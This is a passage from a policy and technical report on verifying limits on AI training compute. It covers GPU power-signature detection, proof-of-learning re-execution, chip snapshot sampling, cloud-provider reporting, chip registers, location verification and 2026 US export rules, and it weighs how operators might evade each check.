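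An operator might also duplicate work on paper. It gains nothing by really performing useless operations, because the chips then have no time for a hidden run. The fraud is to declare operations that the chips never performed. Sensors can't expose this, so Baker and colleagues assign the problem to the check of declared jobs and suggest a defence against each version of the trick:

- An operator may claim to have run the same job many times when it ran it once. The inspector can search for near-identical jobs and allow only a few, since an efficient operator would normally save the first result and reuse it.
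- A declared program may contain calculations that have no effect on the result, which the operator skips in practice. A compiler or an AI model could look for them, and the inspector could check whether the trained model performs as well as its declared computation would predict. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest version to counter.
- An operator may declare answers from a large model but produce them more cheaply. The inspector can require the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

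An inspector could look at how power use changes from moment to moment instead of estimating operations. A chip-hour would count as explained if its power pattern matched the job the operator declared for it.

### Tests of power signatures

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, which an outside inspector could do without relying on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the weights, because power use briefly dips, seemingly because memory speed limits this step.

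Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, such as spreading out the updates or mixing in decoy inference. When tested on each disguise after training on the others, the classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the four. It caught 48% to 88% for the hardest disguise, which combined decoy inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would need more chip-hours than usual.

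They also report results from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who used the GPUs' own readings. Accuracy averaged about 98% across 20 families of disguise but was only 43% for the hardest, which was a similar mixture of inference and low-rank adaptation.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, but compute accounting can work without them because it treats anything that doesn't match the declaration as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from declared work, meaning inference and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three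 seconds.

The method's weak point is the reference recording, which the inspector has to make on the operator's hardware. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, one kind of hidden training became undetectable. Testing the detector with known, ordinary training would not have revealed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of such training. The inspector therefore has to supervise the recording and test the detector with a job that resembles the declared work as closely as a disguised one would.

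Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a large hidden run would trigger alarms on many chips at once, a pattern inspectors could look for. But both experiments used only one GPU, and Kimpson's model had just 168 million parameters. An alarm also indicates only that work was undeclared, not how many operations it involved.

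Combining sensors with a check of the declared jobs may help most. Kimpson reports finding, in another 2026 paper with Baker and Graham, that power readings limit hidden computation much more tightly when the inspector can re-run the declared work.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The inspector randomly chooses pairs of consecutive checkpoints from a training run, reruns the training between them with the declared code and data, and checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint. Jia and colleagues introduced this in 2021 as proof-of-learning, a way to settle who had trained a model. For inference, the inspector would regenerate the answers to randomly chosen prompts.

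The inspector needs to repeat only a modest number of segments. If 3.2% of the declared work is false, choosing 93 equal-sized segments at random gives a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. The inspector then has to recognise it as false, which is harder.

An operator could splice together pieces of two different runs, leaving a break at only one point, which a random sample would probably miss. Or the declared training code could copy finished weights hidden in the "data" instead of training the model. Baker and colleagues describe defences that Choi and colleagues tested in 2023. The inspector can require random starting weights and a random data order, so the operator can't choose either to produce a particular result. The inspector can also check every segment for sudden jumps in the weights, which needs little compute. Another test checks whether the model fits the most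 recent training data better than other data, as a model usually does after real training.

The experiments supported these defences, but Baker and colleagues describe the testing as limited and expect that new attacks could appear. In April 2026, Ansari still listed proof-of-learning among the mechanisms that need research and development. It is particularly hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

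An inspector who repeats an honestly reported computation may also get slightly different results. Computers round after each operation, and GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. For inference, operators could remove the differences by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. For training, the inspector has to allow some error, though in Choi and colleagues' experiments this error was small compared with the signs of cheating.

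Operators won't hand their weights and data to a rival government. The inspector would therefore repeat the work on a trusted cluster, a small set of machines with no outside connection. The inspector supplies and secures the machines so that the results are reliable, while the operator controls what leaves the room. Both sides must accept this facility, but they don't have to trust each other's data centers.

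### Matching snapshots to a training history

Shavit's design, described earlier, uses hashed snapshots and training transcripts to combine re-execution with evidence from the chips. The snapshots must come at random times, because otherwise the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The operator keeps the transcripts and at first gives the inspector only their hashes.

The inspector then visits a random sample of chips, confirming each one's serial number, reading its stored hashes and looking for physical tampering. The operator has to provide a transcript that explains each snapshot, and the two sides test it on a trusted cluster. A valid transcript shows the total computation used in the run, which a single chip's record does not.

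Shavit calculates how many chips the inspector has to sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, and *H* is the run's size in FLOP. The operator owns *C* chips, each of which performs *a* FLOP and takes *f* snapshots per day. The run lasts *T* days, and the monitoring period lasts *T_m* days.

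A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would need 317 chips if each performs 10^15 FLOP per second, as Shavit assumes. That is 0.32% of the chips in a data center with 100,000. If a chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of storing at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.30% chance of finding a chip with evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspector has to examine about 760 chips over the year, or 63 a month.

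Shavit's own table includes these results for the number of chips to inspect per year:

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | out of reach | 60 | 6,020 |

The calculation slightly overstates what the inspector can detect, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP of a run doesn't prove that the run went any further. The calculation therefore covers only runs of at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would set H at half that amount and examine about 1,530 chips a year. But real chips rarely reach their peak speed. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run would need more chips, which would make it easier to find, and about 610 inspections would be enough.

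The method can therefore detect a run that uses less than 1% of a data center, which a power meter could not distinguish from measurement error. But the inspector has to trust firmware inside the operator's own chips. Physical inspection provides some protection, since Shavit expects most attacks on the hardware to leave visible damage.

The transcript test is the less certain part. In ordinary proof-of-learning, the forger has only a finished model and has to invent its history. Here the operator knows the true history and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the original run. An operator could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that the inspector can regenerate from a short seed. That rule would need an exception for fine-tuning, which starts from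 a finished model.

The records would also be a burden. A single checkpoint can fill terabytes, and the operator has to keep transcripts even for small runs, because snapshots from small and large runs look the same. Chips that simulate the weather have no training history, so Shavit would exempt some chips from taking snapshots until there is a reliable way to tell such work from training. The guarantee would then cover only the monitored chips. The sampling formula also takes C as given, so an operator who kept a second set of chips off the inspector's list could pass every inspection.

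## Adding up across data centers, cloud providers and unregistered chips

An inspector can account for all the computation at one data center and still miss most of a training run. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s in each of five data centers for 30 days. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, each site performs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the five sites together reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Using low-communication training, the developer could train one model across all five sites over ordinary long-distance lines. Each site's accounts would be correct, but none would show a run above the threshold.

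Whoever combines the accounts has to find out that the five customers are one company and make sure no chip is counted twice. They also need a way to tell whether there was a sixth site.

### What a cloud provider knows

Many developers rent their chips, so a government can question the cloud company as well as the developer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks keep records, verify identities and stop illicit payments. A provider could, for example, refuse to rent out a very large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. The proposal draws partly on interviews with six commercial providers, and it relies mostly on data that providers already collect:

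| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | yes | much of it |
| Number of chips rented, and for how long | yes, for billing | hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | yes, for maintenance | by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Use of each chip's processing units and memory | at some providers | by changing the job, probably at some cost in speed |
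| Code, data and training settings | no | – |

A provider therefore has a good upper bound on the computation an account has used, but is much less certain who controls the account. Anyone adding up computation across providers needs to know who controls each account.

Providers can also estimate what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, which distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt this result would carry over to commercial data centers, because researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could send a false report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest also collecting a declaration from the customer, and investigating when the classifier is unsure.

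Some of the largest developers own their data centers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use, so that it can't avoid reporting by having no outside customers, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

### Joining the reports

The total computation for customer k is a sum over providers p and accounts a:

T(k) = Σ_p Σ_a x(a, p) × o(a, k)

Here x(a, p) is the computation that account a used at provider p, and o(a, k) is 1 if customer k controls that account and 0 otherwise. A provider can calculate x from its bills, but it can't determine o by itself because the customer's other accounts are with its competitors.

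Filling in o requires a common identifier. A company registration number would work for an honest customer, but the developer with five data centers could rent through five shell companies. Banks address this problem by identifying the "beneficial owner", the person or organisation that ultimately controls an account, and they may commission intelligence reports on risky customers. Heim and colleagues suggest similar checks for anyone who wants enough chips to train a frontier model. Few customers want that many, so the checks could be thorough.

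A developer can also avoid being reported by splitting a training run among providers. If each provider only has to report customers who use 10^25 FLOP or more, the developer with five providers appears in no report. Criminals split bank transactions for the same reason, a practice known as structuring. To catch a 10^25 FLOP run divided equally among m providers, each has to report customers who use 10^25 ÷ m FLOP or more. With 20 providers, that threshold is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 500 H100s for a month, which would include many customers who train nothing large. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form and someone to combine the reports.

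Resellers cause the opposite error, an overcount. A small cloud company might rent 10,000 chips from a larger one and rent them out again. If both companies reported the same chip-hours, those hours would be counted twice. Listing the chips' unique identifiers in the reports would expose the duplicates, but it would also give the body that joins the reports an inventory of every provider's chips.

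Joining reports by owner can't find a training run whose participants have no common owner. The participants in Covenant-72B supplied their own chips, so each would appear in the reports as a separate small customer. For a company with many projects, T(k) may be far above the computation used to train any one model. The joined reports are most useful for deciding whom to question.

A government agency is the obvious candidate to combine the records, but the chipmaker Nvidia has started to collect similar information. It now requires "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, to provide customer lists and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information. A supplier with lists from many neoclouds could notice a customer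 that appears on several.

### Rules on rented chips in 2026

The revoked Executive Order 14110 would also have made cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers.

American export controls left a gap for rented chips until November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that its rules didn't cover cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in a third country.

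The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centers have to investigate direct and indirect ownership, so the rule supplies part of the indicator o, at least for these customers.

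The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, they would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. However, the rule doesn't limit how long a customer may use that capacity.

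The rule also adds up across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This would include many sites run by one cloud company, but probably not sites of unrelated companies that a customer connects itself. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten such companies would be below the threshold at each one and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 41 days. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on how the aggregation should work, and the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

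Some uses are exempt, so Chinese companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. A data center that relies on this exemption has to know what the customer is running, but most providers can't inspect the code.

In Europe and California, the computation thresholds create duties for developers, not for the companies that rent them chips. Heim and colleagues note that the European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their power, data traffic and energy use. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site with around 400 such chips would have to report. The reports could help a regulator find sites, but they don't include the number of AI chips.

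### Keeping a register of chips

A chip register lists which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. It could begin at the factory, where the manufacturer records each chip's unique identifier and first buyer. Later owners would report sales and moves, and the chip would stay on the list until someone confirmed its destruction. For any group of chips, the books then have to balance:

chips made = chips located + chips confirmed destroyed + chips missing

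A seller can check some limits from its own sales records, without any mechanism on the chip. For example, an American rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. But this limit does little to restrict training. If American customers bought a million H200s, half a million could go to China, and together these could perform 10^25 FLOP in 14 hours at the usual speed.

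A register that follows chips after the sale needs other evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sales record | who first bought the chip | resale, theft and use |
| Attestation | a device with the chip's private key has just answered | where the device is and who is using it |
| Delay measurement | the device is within a certain distance of a server | which building it is in and who is using it |
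| Site inspection | the chip was in the building that day | where it is on other days, and its work |
| Cloud provider's records | which account rented the chip | who controls the account |

Broken chips are a weak point in a register because some owners could report a working chip as scrap and sell it. At the rate of GPU faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, a million chips would have about 60,000 faults a year, though many of the affected chips might need only a restart or a repair. To prevent false reports, the register's rules would have to require owners to return scrapped chips or have someone witness their destruction.

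### Measuring location by delay

A chip can't reliably report its own position, because the owner controls the building and the network around it. Delay-based location verification uses the time that signals need to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the exchange:

d ≤ v × (t − p) ÷ 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the time for the whole exchange, p is the minimum time the chip needs to sign, and v is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre, v is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after three milliseconds and signing takes at least one, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious inspector would assume the chip could be up to 300 kilometres away.

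A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip's key is near the server. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. An attacker who extracted the key could use it on another device near the server while the chip ran abroad.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data center in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city about 15 miles away.

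Location checks can help enforce a limit on training by assigning chips to the right accounts. If 10,000 registered chips respond from near a data center that declares 8,000, the inspector knows to look for another 2,000. The responses don't show which chips work together, or for whom.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. As drafted, it would require exported AI chips to be tracked through site inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength, since a company's statement is useful only if the company is reliable.

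The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the group included the Chip Security Act and that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it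 had not become law by 4 December.

Nvidia already has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

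Coverage is small so far, since 100,000 chips would be only 1% of the world total if there were ten million AI chips, as Shavit assumed. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and hasn't explained what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The tool's signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, although the older H100 can also produce attestations.

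Both the act and Nvidia's requirement concern chips outside the United States. That suits export control, but a register for limits on training would also have to include chips in American data centers and chips from other manufacturers, including those made in China.

### A licence issuer that keeps the total

The issuer of offline licences could keep a running total without tracking anyone's work. Suppose it has a budget of B FLOP for a certain period. It gives chip i an allowance of g_i, and refuses any new licence that would break the condition:

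Σ_i g_i ≤ B

If all chips need licences and no allowance carries over from an earlier period, their combined work can't exceed B. Each chip enforces its own allowance, but only the issuer's ledger contains the sum. The issuer is therefore an aggregation layer even if the chips never report their work to it.

A single budget for the whole world would be far too tight. As calculated earlier, ten million chips sharing 10^25 FLOP could each run for only 42 minutes. To allow more, the issuer would need a separate budget for each project and would have to ask which chips belong to the project, who owns them, and whether the project starts from an existing model. The issuer would then hold confidential plans for every large AI project, and its limits would depend on owners telling the truth.

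The issuer would also learn things that nobody had declared. Petrie's sample licence lasts a little over six days on a busy H100, so each chip would need about 58 a year. The dates when chips used up their licences would show roughly how long they had been switched on. If 10,000 chips repeatedly started and stopped together, they would probably be working on one job. Owners could obscure this pattern by starting licences on different days, and might have good commercial reasons to do so.

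With ten million chips, the issuer would sign about 580 million licences a year, or 18 per second. Computers could easily sign that many, but people could not review each request. The issuer would therefore have to approve owners and projects in bulk and let software renew the licences. An attacker who took over that software could give out allowances beyond the budget.

Owners would depend heavily on the issuer. If it stopped signing licences and the renewal dates were evenly spread, about a sixth of all busy chips would halt each day, and within a week none would be running. A deliberate government decision or a technical failure could cause this. Licences that lasted 60 days would leave time to repair the system or appeal to a court. They would also let an owner who had just renewed keep computing for 60 days after the issuer refused further licences, during which 10,000 H100s could perform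 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Chips outside the register

A small gap in the register is enough to break a strict limit. Dividing the limit by an H100's yearly work of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives the number of untracked chips that could reach it within a year:

| Limit on one run | Untracked H100s needed | Share of ten million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.0008% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.008% |
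| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 0.08% |

If there were ten million chips in total, a register would have to include more than 99.99% of them to rule out a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP by counting alone. The requirement is looser for the largest models, since a hidden run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need about 40,000 untracked H100s for a year.

Estimates of smuggling are well above these numbers. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two days. The smuggled chips were surely spread among many buyers, but a buyer with 1% of them could still reach 10^25 FLOP in seven months. According to Faisal's report on the defence bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,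 acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smuggling to China continues.

Older chips are a larger gap, and a legal one, in any scheme that needs new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The second figure comes from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne note that it would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would then stay important for longer.

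Even after that, the old chips could perform as many operations as before. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of it in three years, but their number matters more than their share when a limit is fixed in FLOP. Regulators would need to account for these chips even more carefully if they lowered the limit as training methods improved.

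Adding a device to existing chips would be faster than waiting for new chips with it built in. But Petrie and Aarne warn that smugglers could divert some chips before the device was fitted, which would be harder to do if the device were built in. A plain register avoids this delay because it can include chips of any age, as long as their owners declare them.

Inspectors are much better at finding missing chips than at finding chips that were never registered. If 790 of the 100,000 chips registered at a site have disappeared, an inspector who picks 380 from the register at random and looks for them has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. Sampling the register can't reveal chips that aren't on it, so to find those, inspectors need the factory's production records, tips from employees, or signs of an undeclared site. A site with 790 H100s would draw about a megawatt, which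 is small for a data center and could easily pass for ordinary industrial use.

### Objections to central registers

Companies have good reason to keep their computing records private. A competitor could infer from a sudden increase in a developer's rented chips that a new model is coming, and a complete register would be a valuable target for spies. Heim and colleagues would limit detailed reporting to very large customers. Under their proposal, providers would give regulators summary figures and keep the details confidential unless an investigation or court case required them.

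Cryptography could hide the separate figures too. Suppose two providers agree on a secret random number. One adds it to the customer's usage before reporting, and the other subtracts it. The number cancels in the sum, so the regulator learns the customer's total usage but not the amount at either provider. The providers still have to know that they are reporting on the same customer, and the regulator can't tell whether either figure is true. Auditors would have to check some of the original records, which would sacrifice some of the privacy.

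Governments also object to foreign control. The November rule applies to American chips in data centers anywhere in the world, and exporters now also need licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for most sales to American-owned companies. An executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin that more safeguards could help but worried about "vilifying an entire region". Heim and colleagues argue that oversight has to be multilateral, because developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. Countries could keep separate registers, exchange totals and let one another inspect a sample of their sites. They could also divide a global budget among national licence issuers. No government could then switch off another country's chips, but each would have to trust the others' ledgers and inspections.

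Concentration of power is harder to deal with. Nvidia already decides who receives scarce chips. According to Faisal's report on its customer lists, Nvidia can also take chips back if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule. A compulsory register would add to Nvidia's power if Nvidia ran it, and would give the government similar power if an agency did.

The usual response is to require approval from several parties, as Petrie and Aarne propose for firmware updates. Different kinds of update could require approval from different parties. The parties also have to agree on how to change the list of approvers, because an update could change who approves later updates.

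Shared approval works better for changes to the rules than for licences. If six of nine governments have to sign, any four can block a decision. Blocking a rule change leaves the old rule in force, but blocking licence renewals stops chips, so four governments could shut down data centers in the other five by not signing. Letting chips run unless six governments object would prevent this. But a chip without a network connection would have to receive the objection from its owner, who has a strong incentive to withhold it.
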